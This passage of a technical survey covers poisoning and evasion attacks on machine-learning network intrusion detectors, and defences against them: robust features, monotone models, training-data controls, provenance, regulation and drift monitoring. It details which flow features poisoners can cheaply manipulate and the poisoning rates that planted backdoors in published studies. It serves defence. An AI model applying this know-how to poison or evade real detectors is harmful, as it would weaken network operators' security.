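Robust algorithms reduce the effect of each point an attacker inserts, while the choice of features determines which points the attacker can insert. That choice can make an intrusion impossible no matter how many points the attacker sends.

The mean-and-radius detector shows how. Divide its features into those the attacker can set freely in his inserted points and those that keep their ordinary values whatever he does. Let $c$ and $u$ be the distances from the mean to the intrusion along the two groups, so that $D^2=c^2+u^2$. The attacker can move the mean only along the first group, so the intrusion always stays at least $u$ away from it. If $u$ exceeds the radius $r$, the detector never accepts the intrusion. If $u$ is smaller, the mean has to travel

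$$c-\sqrt{r^2-u^2}$$

instead of $D-r$.

The most distant web attack that Kloft and Laskov measured lay about 1.18 radii from the mean. If the costly features account for half of the squared distance, the attacker must move the mean by 0.28 radii instead of 0.18, and needs about 22 percent of the training data instead of 15. To block this attack completely, the costly features would have to account for at least 72 percent of the squared distance. For an attack five radii from the mean, 4 percent is enough. A few costly features can therefore stop an intrusion that looks very different from normal traffic, but they only slow down one that resembles it.

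### Editing a table and sending real traffic

Many published attacks change the numbers in a feature table directly. An outside attacker can't do this and has to send packets from which the detector will compute the desired feature values. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) calls the first kind of change feature-space and the second problem-space. After a problem-space change, the traffic must still be valid and carry out the attack. Padding or delaying a packet usually meets this requirement, but changing the destination address sends the attack to the wrong machine.

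Features also depend on one another. Suppose a connection carries 5,000 bytes in 10 packets over 2 seconds, which is 2,500 bytes and 5 packets per second. If the sender stretches it to 10 seconds, the rates fall to 500 bytes and 1 packet per second. To keep the original byte rate, the sender would have to send 25,000 bytes, which changes the total byte count. In an image, by contrast, an attacker can change one pixel without changing its neighbours.

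According to elShehaby and Matrawy, each additional correlated feature halves the chance that the changes an attacker wants are compatible. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tests how much these dependencies hinder an attacker. Zaro attacked four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset, by altering the 42 of its 82 flow features that depend at least partly on what the attacker's machine sends and when. Between 74 and 93 percent of the altered flows broke an identity such as bytes per second equalling bytes divided by duration. Zaro then repeated the attack, recomputing the dependent features after every step. When typical features could change up to fivefold, a convolutional network detected 18.7 percent of the attack flows without this correction and 20.7 percent with it. The differences for the other three detectors were smaller,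 and none was statistically significant.

Dependencies that a formula can express therefore seem to give little protection. An attacker may find it harder to construct packets that produce the desired numbers, which Zaro did not attempt.

All of this work concerns evasion, where the attacker must keep the attack working. Poisoning lacks that constraint, because the points inserted into the training data don't have to be attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy rate the destination port as one of the safest features, because an attack on a mail server fails if it goes to a different port. But a poisoner wants to keep the port the same, and making harmless connections to the same server on that port takes almost no effort. An operator who worries about retraining should therefore ask how hard it is to produce the attack's feature values with harmless traffic, which ratings made for evasion do not measure.

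### Payloads, flow records and wider context

An attacker controls every byte of the payloads they send, except what the exploit must contain. Harmless payloads with similar byte patterns are easy to produce, which helps explain why BAE Systems needed so few points against HMMPayl. Payload inspection is also becoming less practical. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that it may be more accurate than flow analysis but needs a lot of computing power and fails on encrypted data.

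Flow records describe traffic in both directions, but the sender directly controls only the number, size and timing of his own packets. The server decides how it replies, though the sender can often influence the reply through his choice of request, for example by downloading a large file to get a large response.

Features that cover many connections, such as the number of different ports a machine contacts in 30 seconds, are harder to judge. elShehaby and Matrawy treat them as mostly inaccessible to the attacker. That is too optimistic if the attacker already controls a machine on the network, because he can raise the count by opening more connections. Lowering it is harder, because he has to do less, work more slowly or spread the activity over several machines.

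In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) survey detectors that use such wider context. They conclude that the context can improve detection when an attack leaves a pattern across time or between machines. The size of the gain depends heavily on how carefully researchers test for it. The detector also has to keep a growing record of past connections, and an attacker who spaces actions further apart than the period the record covers avoids the feature altogether.

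### Backdoors in flow-based detectors

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila et al., 2023) tested poisoning under constraints close to those of a real network. The attacker could add connections but could not alter or remove existing ones or influence labels. The detectors classified traffic from connection logs, mostly using counts, sums, minima and maxima over 30-second windows. On recordings of a botnet in a university network, poisoning 0.1 percent of the training points allowed up to 70 percent of previously detected malicious points to evade detection when they carried the backdoor's pattern. With 1 percent poisoned, the success rate reached 95 percent. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, could barely separate the poisoned training points from clean ones.

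The attack concentrated on the eight most informative features. Severi and colleagues identified these features about as well by training a simple model on the attacker's own data as by querying the detector, so keeping the feature list secret may not help much.

The choice of features greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. Severi and colleagues also tried features that an autoencoder had learned from blocks of 100 connections. The attack then succeeded only 6.6 percent of the time with 1 percent of the training data poisoned, and 63 percent of the time with 10 percent poisoned, even though the added connections made up half of each poisoned block. The comparison is imperfect because the new detector also grouped connections differently. Still, an attacker probably finds it harder to manipulate a feature that mixes many properties of many connections than a total they can raise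 directly.

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report far lower poisoning rates. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with over 80 flow features, and say that poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data, or ten rows in a million, was enough to plant a backdoor. Their own results for brute-force attacks are less dramatic at that rate:

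| Poisoned training data | Backdoor success | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The headline figure is more accurate for timing features. Backdoors that used the total time between packets in one direction, or the longest gap between packets, almost always succeeded at the lowest poisoning rates. Backdoors that used a single packet rate needed more poisoning, but those that combined two packet rates also worked at very low poisoning rates. Accuracy on clean data did not noticeably change.

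Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to find the features a backdoor uses. For each feature, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the model label most attack flows as benign, trying a fixed addition, a fixed replacement value and values copied from benign traffic. Sensitivity to a feature is not enough to identify a backdoor, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned model, the backdoor's feature ranked only 21st by this measure.

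The defender therefore trains a reference model of the same design on a small set of trusted data and runs the same search on it. A feature is suspicious if the two models differ in the size of the change required or in how often the change succeeds. When the backdoor used flow duration, that feature scored 1.07 and the next highest scored 0.67. When the backdoor used the total time between the server's packets, that feature came second, with 0.89 against 0.91 for the server's packet rate. The method narrows down the suspect features well, but the paper overstates its results by claiming that the poisoned feature always stands out.

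The repair in the table removes the neurons that respond most to the suspected pattern and then trains the model further on clean data. It worked well except at 0.005 percent, the lowest rate at which the backdoor always succeeded.

These results come from one dataset and one type of network, and Spelter and colleagues edited rows of the feature table instead of sending traffic. Changing only the duration of a connection produces a row that no real connection could have, so the study is better evidence about someone who can tamper with stored training data than about an outsider. A simple defence against tampering would be to check that each row satisfies the identities Zaro used, though a careful attacker could satisfy them too. If a detector is in use for a long time, the reference model's trusted data may become old, and ordinary drift could then also make the two models differ.

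### Auditing a feature set

elShehaby and Matrawy turn their judgement of each feature into a score between 0, for features that an attacker cannot usefully change, and 1:

$$PS=\sqrt[5]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5}.$$

The five factors are whether the connection needs the field to function, how many values the feature can take, how many other features correlate with it, whether the attacker can reach it, and whether changing it means altering the whole flow. If any factor is zero, the score is zero. With $k$ correlated features, $p_3=0.5+0.5/2^k$, so the sender's mean packet size would score about 0.78 if it had three correlated features. The score is zero for 25 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, and for 38 of the 88 in an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

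An audit for poisoning needs to consider how hard each feature is for an attacker to change in a harmless inserted point, as well as in the attack itself. The table below rates six features on both. The last column uses results from Spelter and colleagues. "High" means that a backdoor using this feature alone nearly always worked at the lowest poisoning rates, so the model easily learned to rely on it.

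| Feature | Who can change it, and which way | Cost to the attack | Cost to a harmless inserted point | Model's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between packets | Either end can raise it with one pause; lowering it takes both | Small, unless speed matters | Almost none | High |
| Total time between the sender's packets | Sender, up or down | Small for a break-in, large for a flood | Almost none | High |
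| Total time between the server's packets | Server; the sender can raise it by spacing out requests | Small for a break-in | Almost none | High |
| Server's packets per second | Server; the sender can influence it through his requests | Depends on the reply the attack needs | Small if an ordinary request draws a similar reply | Lower |
| Destination port | Sender, to any value | Usually ends the attack | Almost none | Not tested |
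| Different ports one machine contacts in 30 seconds | Whoever controls the machine; up with more connections, down by working more slowly | Large for a fast scan | Moderate, since a burst may itself raise an alert | Not tested |

An operator can fill in the last column for their own detector by retraining it without each feature and comparing how many attacks it catches. The first features to remove or restrict are those that the model relies on heavily and that a poisoner can change with almost no effort. Here, those are the three timing features.

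Few flow features are hard for a poisoner to change. The best candidates are probably effects of a successful intrusion that a poisoner cannot reproduce by sending harmless traffic from outside, such as a web server opening connections to machines it has never contacted.

### Models that can only grow more suspicious

A detector can keep a feature that an attacker can change if changing it in the easier direction never helps the attacker. A monotone model guarantees this for chosen features, because raising one or more of them while leaving the rest of the input unchanged never lowers the suspicion score.

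Most work on this idea concerns malware detectors, which attackers can often mislead by adding harmless-looking content to a malicious file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector: use any classifier with only features that are hard to modify, or use a monotone classifier with only features that attackers can increase but not decrease. The paper also proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. This supports the view that the choice of features matters at least as much for robustness as the learning algorithm.

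*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) gets the same property by taking the maximum of the evidence in a file instead of the sum, so added content cannot cancel out the malicious part. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) develops a looser option, which limits how far the features that are easy for an attacker to change can together shift the score.

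Network traffic partly fits this scheme. Adding connections to a time window can only raise counts, totals and maxima and lower minima, but it can move averages and rates either way. If a detector uses only counts, totals, maxima and minima, and none of these changes can lower its score, then a backdoor made of extra connections, like the one Severi and colleagues planted, cannot work. Whatever the training data contained, the attack with the extra connections scores at least as high as the attack alone. Severi and colleagues did not test such a model, but this result follows from its design as long as the attacker can only add traffic. If the attacker can also split activity between several windows or machines, the counts fall and the guarantee no longer helps.

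Monotone models do not prevent adversarial drift. Retraining can teach the detector to score high counts the same as moderate ones, and a flat score is still monotone. The attack would then pass undetected without the attacker adding any pattern.

### Poisoning the choice of features

Many systems choose their features automatically, and an attacker who can influence the training data may also be able to influence which features are chosen. Xiao, Biggio and Brown (2018), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on malware data. One of the methods they attacked was LASSO, which fits a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and keeps the features with nonzero weights. Poisoning less than 5 percent of the training samples made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

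*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) helps to explain how poisoned training data can change which features are selected. A dataset can contain an "unstable" feature, which the selection method leaves out but would include if an attacker added a few well-chosen examples. The paper constructs a selection problem in which an attacker who cannot see the data will very likely fail, because they do not know which feature is unstable. An attacker who can see the data finds the feature and succeeds easily. Someone who can listen to a network's traffic is closer to the attacker who can see the data.

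The simplest precaution is to choose the features once, by an audit or on data from a trusted period, rather than at each retraining. If the automatic method later proposes a new feature, an analyst can check whether outsiders control it. However, a fixed list may miss features that become useful later.

### What the protection costs in detection

One objection is that features are often both easy for an attacker to change and informative. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* points out that, for security classifiers in general, many easily changed features improve accuracy when nobody is trying to evade detection.

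elShehaby and Matrawy measured almost no loss. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network's F1 score fell from 0.9557 with all features to 0.9544 with only the hardest to change, and a random forest's fell from 0.9607 to 0.9585. In a separate test, hiding the easily changed features from an already trained model reduced the success of two evasion attacks from 60 and 20 percent to zero. That zero is unsurprising, since the model no longer saw the features the attacks mostly relied on. Hiding features without retraining is also risky. On a third dataset it cut the F1 score of one support vector machine from 0.99 to 0.44, although adjusting the model's thresholds and class weights recovered much of the loss.

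The small loss after retraining may reflect the benchmarks more than the features. On UNSW-NB15, the support vector machine had an F1 score of 0.9543 with both the full and reduced feature sets. Since removing so many features did not change the score, the attacks in the dataset are probably too easy to separate from normal traffic for the test to reveal a loss. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list limited diversity as a common fault of such benchmarks.

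Studies of malware detection report larger drawbacks. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an earlier monotone classifier by Incer and colleagues lost 13 percent of its detection rate in a test over time. Herzog and colleagues say that monotone detectors often lose significant accuracy on unmodified files, because harmless features can no longer count in a file's favour. They also say that detectors with a fixed list of features cannot use features that emerge after training. None of these findings shows how quickly network features that are hard for an attacker to change go out of date compared with those that are easy to change. Operators would need to know this before fixing a feature list for years.

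Another limit is that features that make known attacks hard to disguise do not necessarily reveal new ones. In Zaro's tests, two tree-based detectors caught at least 99.7 percent of known attacks when the attacker could roughly double typical features, and an exact search confirmed that almost no change within those limits would evade them. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees relied on server responses and other features that the attacker could not alter. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of training, the same detectors caught on average 76 and 40 percent of it, with the false-positive rate set to 1 percent. Two anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic caught 10.5 and 4.6 percent.

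An operator considering a smaller feature set should therefore compare it with the full set on later traffic and on attack types left out of training, at a false-alarm rate the analysts can handle. If the smaller set misses too many attacks, the operator can combine a detector that uses only the features that are hard for attackers to change with one that uses all the features, forming a dissimilar pair like those described in the previous section.

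## Controlling which traffic the detector learns from

Besides using robust algorithms and features that are hard for an attacker to manipulate, an operator can control which traffic enters the training data. This can help as much as a better algorithm. If an attacker supplies 10 percent of the training data, halving that share protects the mean-and-radius detector almost as well as replacing its mean with a median.

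Keeping an attacker's share of the training traffic low enough also defeats an attack completely. Keeping every attacker below 5 percent would have stopped all 20 of the web attacks that Kloft and Laskov measured, at least under the conditions of their model. Controls on the data work with any learning algorithm, so an operator who has bought a detector and cannot change how it learns can still use them.

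The main objection to controlling the training traffic is that the operator usually can't tell which traffic is hostile. Every control therefore discards some harmless traffic too, and the detector later raises false alarms about similar traffic. Several popular controls also leave the attacker's share of the training traffic unchanged.

### Screening with the current model

The simplest control is to check new data with the current model before training the next model on it. BAE Systems recommends leaving out points that the existing models class as obviously anomalous or malicious. This adds almost no computation, because the detector already scores all the traffic, and it keeps out single extreme points that can badly distort a mean.

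Screening does much less against slow poisoning, where it is a serious obstacle only to intrusions that look very unlike normal traffic. Suppose that a detector keeps all its data and starts with 1,000 clean points. Without screening, an attacker could send the intrusion repeatedly, and 4,000 copies would make the detector accept a target five radii from the mean. With screening, the attacker would need about 53,600 points, as calculated earlier. But for a target at 1.18 radii, the most distant of the measured web attacks, the attacker would need 180 points without screening and 197 with it.

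Slow poisoning can pass screening by the current model because each new point is placed at an edge that earlier points have already moved. In BAE Systems' experiments, every inserted point had to pass this screening, and 0.486 percent of the training set was still enough against HMMPayl.

A stricter version also tests each new point against an older, trusted model that stays fixed. Every inserted point must then lie within one radius of the original mean, so the mean can't move further than that, and the detector never accepts anything beyond two radii. The nearby web attacks remain possible. The test also rejects legitimate traffic that has changed since the trusted model was built, so the operator has to replace that model periodically, and each replacement gives the attacker a new starting point.

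### Detectors that learn from their own predictions

Screening makes a detector depend on its own past classifications, which can cause false alarms even without an attacker. The k-means detector that BAE Systems tested sets its threshold so that a fixed percentage of the training points falls inside. If that percentage were 99.5 and the detector retrained every week on the traffic it had just accepted, each new model would reject the outermost 0.5 percent of what the previous one accepted. After a year, the detector would accept only 77 percent of ordinary traffic and flag the rest, even though the traffic had not changed.

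The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold at three standard deviations of the accepted data. If the traffic is normally distributed, the accepted region then shrinks to about 2.95 of the original standard deviations and stops there.

If all the traffic from a legitimate new service falls outside the accepted region, the detector discards the examples it would need to learn that service, and it keeps raising false alarms until somebody intervenes.

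Self-labelling can also make a detector too permissive. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) studied DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. After they removed biases from the original evaluation, the detector's performance fell quickly because it was training on its own errors. An intrusion detector that treats every unflagged connection as normal could fail in the same way, because learning a missed attack as normal traffic would make it more likely to miss that attack again.

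### Random selection from a pool

BAE Systems also suggests choosing retraining points at random from a larger pool. An attacker then cannot be sure that any particular inserted point will enter the training data, which BAE Systems expects to make an attack take more effort.

Suppose the pool holds 10,000 new points, 500 of them from the attacker, and the operator trains on a random 1,000. On average, 50 of the selected points come from the attacker, which is still 5 percent. In about 95 percent of draws, the attacker's share is between 3.7 and 6.3 percent. But slow poisoning extends over many draws, and the average share over 50 retraining cycles will probably stay within 0.2 percentage points of 5 percent.

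Sampling forces the attacker to send more points only if the operator would otherwise have trained on 1,000 points that the attacker could target, such as the first 1,000 after midnight. Without sampling, the attacker would then need to send only 50 points, whereas getting 50 into a sample of 1,000 drawn from 10,000 takes 500. If the operator would otherwise have trained on all 10,000 points, sampling makes no difference. BAE Systems found that the number of inserted points needed grows in proportion to the training set, so the attacker would need 500 in that case as well.

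An attack's success depends more on chance when it needs only a few points. Some payloads got past HMMPayl after a single inserted point. If the operator samples 10 percent of the pool, an attacker who sends one such point has a 10 percent chance of getting it in, and one who sends 22 has a 90 percent chance of getting in at least one. An attacker who sends ten per cycle has a 96 percent chance within three cycles, so sampling does little to hinder an attacker who can wait.

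Sampling from a wide pool helps against an attacker who concentrates on a short period. If a detector always trains on one quiet hour that carries 2 percent of the day's traffic, an attacker who supplies half of that hour's traffic controls half of the training data. If the operator samples from the whole day instead, the same traffic makes up 1 percent of the training data. The benefit comes from the width of the pool, so taking every tenth point would work just as well. Retraining at irregular times, which BAE Systems also recommends, serves a similar purpose.

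Random selection also prevents the attacker from knowing exactly where the model is. Because they don't know which earlier points the model learned from, they have to stay further inside the accepted region and move the model more slowly. For the same reason, BAE Systems advises operators to keep the training data and the detector's scores secret, though this helps less against an attacker who can listen to the same traffic.

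### Rejecting points that do harm

In reject on negative impact (RONI), the defender trains one model with a new training point and one without it, then compares them on trusted data. If adding the point makes the results clearly worse, the defender discards it.

BAE Systems lists RONI among the defences that future research should examine. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already tested it on a spam filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). RONI identified every email in an attack meant to make the filter block legitimate mail in general, and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not identify emails meant to make the filter block one particular future message, because their effect did not show on the data used for the comparison. Adversarial drift resembles the second attack because it also has one particular target.

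A single point has little effect on the mean-and-radius detector. The table gives the expected number of false alarms on 10,000 trusted points, assuming 1,000 training points, a normal distribution along the line of attack and a radius of three standard deviations.

| Movement of the mean | False alarms per 10,000 ordinary points |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 0.001 radii (one inserted point) | 27 |
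| 0.06 radii (enough for the nearest web attack) | 31 |
| 0.18 radii (enough for the most distant one) | 71 |

RONI would therefore accept every point in the attack. Comparing the current model with a trusted one from before the attack would reveal the larger movement, though the smaller one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. This comparison tests the candidate model rather than filtering individual points. Adding known attacks to the trusted data would also help, but only against drift towards those attacks.

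RONI is also slow. If one training run takes a second, testing 10,000 points takes almost three hours, and a reliable comparison needs several runs per point. Its trusted data go out of date, and points from a legitimate new service may then appear harmful because learning them makes the model worse at classifying old traffic.

### Voting among time slices

Most attacks last for a limited time, and a detector can use this to clean its own training data. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed dividing a long traffic recording into short slices and training a separate small model, or micro-model, on each. Every micro-model then votes on whether each packet is normal, and the final detector trains only on packets with enough normal votes.

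The voting rule has one parameter, $V$, the largest fraction of "abnormal" votes that a packet may receive and still count as normal. If an attack has contaminated a fraction $N_p$ of the micro-models, those models will vote for it and the rest should vote against it. The method removes the attack as long as

$$1-V>N_p.$$

Cretu and colleagues used about 500 hours of traffic and found that slices of three to five hours worked well. Five-hour slices give 100 micro-models. With $V$ at one half, an attack that appears in two slices gets 98 votes against it and is removed from the training data, but an attack that appears in 50 slices remains.

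The paper reports that, in tests with two detectors of packet content, Anagram and Payl, cleaning the training data increased the average detection rate fivefold. This is good evidence that the method works against attacks that are in the data by accident. The paper also states that the method's assumptions fail when attacks are persistent or targeted, and slow poisoning is usually both. An attacker who sends the same small amount of poisoned traffic in every slice influences all the micro-models equally. Many inserted points would pass even if they appeared only once, because they lie within normal traffic.

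Cretu and colleagues also tried weighting each micro-model by the number of packets in its slice. That seems risky, because an attacker could give a micro-model more weight by sending more traffic in its slice.

The method also removes rare legitimate traffic, as Cretu and colleagues intend. They give the random part of a web cookie as an example of data that adds nothing to a model of normal behaviour. But the method would probably also remove a monthly payroll run, and the detector would then raise an alarm about it every month.

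One proposal for persistent attacks is for several sites to exchange models of the traffic they have rejected. If traffic that looks normal at one site matches another site's model of abnormal traffic, the first site inspects it or sends it to a heavily monitored copy of the server to see whether it contains an attack. This should help when the same attack reaches several sites. It would probably miss poisoned traffic sent to only one site, because no other site would have seen it. The monitored server also would not expose poisoned traffic that is harmless in itself, because that traffic would do nothing suspicious there.

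### Limits per source

An operator can cap how many training points each source contributes. This reduces the attacker's share of the training data even if nobody recognises the attack.

How well a per-address cap works depends on how many addresses the attacker has. In the earlier pool of 10,000 points, the attacker's 500 points might all come from one address. If the operator allows at most 50 points per address, busy legitimate machines lose points too. If that cuts the legitimate points from 9,500 to 5,950, the attacker's share falls from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. But if the attacker spreads the same 500 points evenly over ten addresses, the share rises to 7.8 percent, which is worse than having no cap, because the cap removes only legitimate traffic.

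Limits should therefore apply to something an attacker can't easily multiply. On an internal network, this could be a registered device or a user account, since an intruder would have to take over another one to gain a second allowance. On a public website, the operator can limit whole blocks of addresses, which makes the attack harder but won't stop someone who rents access to thousands of infected computers.

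Caps also make the training data less representative of normal traffic. Hundreds of people in one office may share an address, and a backup server may legitimately produce a fifth of all traffic. The operator can give such sources a higher cap, but they then become more attractive to an attacker. To work out how much of the training data an attacker could supply under the caps, the operator has to estimate how many sources of each kind the attacker could plausibly control.

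### Analysts' labels

Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, rely on human experts for protection. Their system, developed at Airbus, uses autoencoders to score events, links related events into graphs and shows the most suspicious graphs to an analyst. The analyst decides whether each graph shows an attack, a false alarm or risky but authorised activity, such as an administrator's work. The system also stores past harmless events for retraining.

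The way the store fills up suggests that this is not an effective answer to slow poisoning, although Dey and colleagues present it as one. Most of the store is a random sample of events with low anomaly scores, which no analyst has checked. Slow poisoning is designed to produce low scores, so its points would enter the store in proportion to the attacker's share of the traffic.

Feedback on false alarms may even help an attacker. The system can add events from false alarms to the store, and it suppresses new alerts that closely resemble old false alarms. An attacker can therefore insert a point that screening would have rejected and have it enter the training data with an analyst's approval. The analyst may be right to call it a false alarm, because the point itself may be harmless.

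The experiment does not settle the question, because the feedback component was unfinished and Dey and colleagues report no poisoning test. The result is still useful for detection, since the system reduced two million events on a simulated company network to a graph of a few dozen that captured a staged break-in.

The other difficulty is that analysts can see only a tiny sample of events, since each simulated machine produced about 100 per second, or 8.6 million a day. Labels are probably more useful when analysts review events in groups rather than one at a time. A hundred harmless connections from one machine, each slightly stranger than the last, might arouse suspicion even if no single one would. Selecting events by how far they have drifted would make better use of the analyst's time.

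### Provenance records and stored examples

To group events in this way, the operator needs to know where they came from. A provenance record stores this for each training example, along with the time, the sensor that captured it, the model version that admitted it and any label an analyst gave it. These records allow the operator to set limits per source, and they help repair the damage after an attack. For example, if an investigation in June finds that an intruder has controlled a laptop since March, the operator can remove everything the laptop contributed. The records take up space, may contain personal data and do not by themselves keep inserted points out.

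Removing the data may not be enough if the detector updates an existing model instead of training a new one. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks without storing old images, and corrupted the images in one task. The corruption reduced performance on classes learned both before and after that task, though it did not affect the other classes when they trained on all the images together. They propose saving the model before each task and returning to the saved version if a test suggests poisoning.

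Their attack caused general damage rather than targeting a particular error, so it differs from adversarial drift. But the study shows that the effects of a bad retraining cycle can remain after the data are gone. Pawlak and colleagues also point out that most data-cleaning methods assume only a small minority of the data is poisoned, whereas an attacker may control most of one small batch. A limit on the attacker's share of the data should therefore apply to each cycle as well as to the total.

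Other detectors keep old examples and replay them alongside new data at every update, so that they don't forget earlier classes of traffic. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on eight classes of traffic from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset in four steps. When the network trained only on the newest classes, it forgot the earlier ones and finished with an accuracy of 0.5 percent. With a memory holding 10 percent of the examples from each class, it reached 99.94 percent.

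A poisoned example in such a memory affects every update for as long as it stays there. If the detector retrains weekly, an example from January can influence about 50 updates by the end of the year. In one of two attacks that Ariffin and colleagues tested on the memory, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95 to 0.53 percent, a drop any operator would notice, even when the memory held only 1 percent of the training data.

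The other attack planted a backdoor that used the time between packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97 percent. In six of nine measurements, 95 to 100 percent of the attack flows with the chosen pattern passed as benign. The other three measurements gave impossible success rates of between 150 and 220 percent, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to flaws in their estimate, such as test data that still contained patterns from earlier rounds. The backdoor clearly worked, but its exact success rate is uncertain.

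The attacker in this study could write directly to the memory and poisoned it again each time the system rebuilt it, so the results do not show how long a single corruption would last. They are also weak evidence about an attacker who can only send traffic. That attacker's points would enter through the random sampling that fills the memory, in proportion to their share of each class. Against an attacker with write access, Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the memory from changes, checking its contents for anomalies and periodically verifying its labels.

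### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is strongest on tampering with training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and possible defences. For poisoning that damages a model generally, NIST discusses cleaning the training data, for example with RONI, and using training methods that tolerate bad data. It treats targeted poisoning as much harder to prevent, and suggests access controls, data validation and records of the data's provenance and integrity. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

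*AI Data Security* gives more practical instructions. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued it in May 2025. The document recommends tracking the origin of data in a signed record that users can add to but not alter. It also recommends checking the data for anomalies before training and using digital signatures and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever the data change).

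These measures would make the attacks on stored examples much harder. They do little against an outsider, because a hash only confirms that a record has not changed since the operator stored it, and traffic that an attacker really sent passes that check. The search for anomalies has the same weakness as screening.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding where it applies. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data. Systems that continue to learn in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs, a requirement that would cover many self-labelling failures. The article leaves the choice of measures to the provider and, like the other two documents, does not limit the share of training data that one outside source may supply.

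Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside Article 15. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count. Article 15 might cover a detector that also helps keep a water treatment plant physically safe.

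## Monitoring for drift and withholding doubtful predictions

Some poisoned traffic will get past any control on the training data, but the operator can still look for its effects. Slow poisoning succeeds only if the training data, the model or both change in the attacker's favour. A drift monitor that detects the change early enough can stop the attack before the intrusion gets through. In the meantime, abstention limits the damage by sending doubtful traffic to an analyst instead of letting it pass as normal.

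Monitoring is also useful when there is no attack, because it shows when ordinary drift has made the model inaccurate. The detector's error rate is the most direct signal, but measuring it requires correct labels. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that, at more than a million samples a day, labelling even 0.01 percent of web data would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. Most of the monitors below therefore work without labels, and the main difficulty with them is deciding which changes matter.

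### Comparing windows of traffic

A two-sample test compares a window of recent traffic with a reference window and measures whether the two could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the fractions of each window with a value of at most $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them,

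$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|,$$

and with $n$ and $m$ points in the two windows, the test signals a change at the 5 percent level when

$$D>1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

With 1,000 connections in each window, the limit is 0.061, roughly the gap between two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.15 standard deviations. With a million connections in each, a difference of 0.005 standard deviations is enough to trigger the test. On a busy network, the test will therefore signal almost every week, usually for changes that don't affect the detector. The test also assumes that connections are independent, but a single backup job can produce thousands of nearly identical ones. An operator who tests 80 features every week at the 5 percent level should expect four false signals a week even if nothing has changed.

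*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) reviews more than a dozen monitors, many of which compare windows in different ways. ADWIN compares the means of an older and a newer part of a window whose length adjusts automatically, and WSTD applies a rank test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Other monitors track the classifier's errors. Many give a warning first and begin to store recent data, then train a replacement on that data if the change continues. This helps an attacker who caused the change, which is one reason to separate the alarm from the decision to retrain.

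For detecting slow poisoning, the choice of reference window matters more than the choice of test. Suppose a feature moves by 0.02 standard deviations a week and each weekly window holds 1,000 points. A test that compares each week with the previous one will signal only slightly more often than if the feature had not moved, although the feature moves by a full standard deviation in a year. A test against a fixed reference window will almost certainly signal within ten weeks. But ordinary drift also accumulates against a fixed reference, so this test will eventually signal on any network that changes.

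### Conformal p-values and abstention

Window tests can show that traffic as a whole has changed, but not which predictions to distrust. Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (2022), both built for malware classifiers, judge each input separately. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) summarise the method in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* and report that Transcendent roughly matches Transcend, and sometimes surpasses it, with less computation.

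The method starts from a measure of how similar an input is to the known examples of a class. The p-value of an input $x$ for class $C$ is the fraction of the class's own examples that are no more typical of the class than $x$ is:

$$p_C(x)=\frac{|\{x_i\in C:\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i,C)\le \mathrm{sim}(x,C)\}|}{|C|},$$

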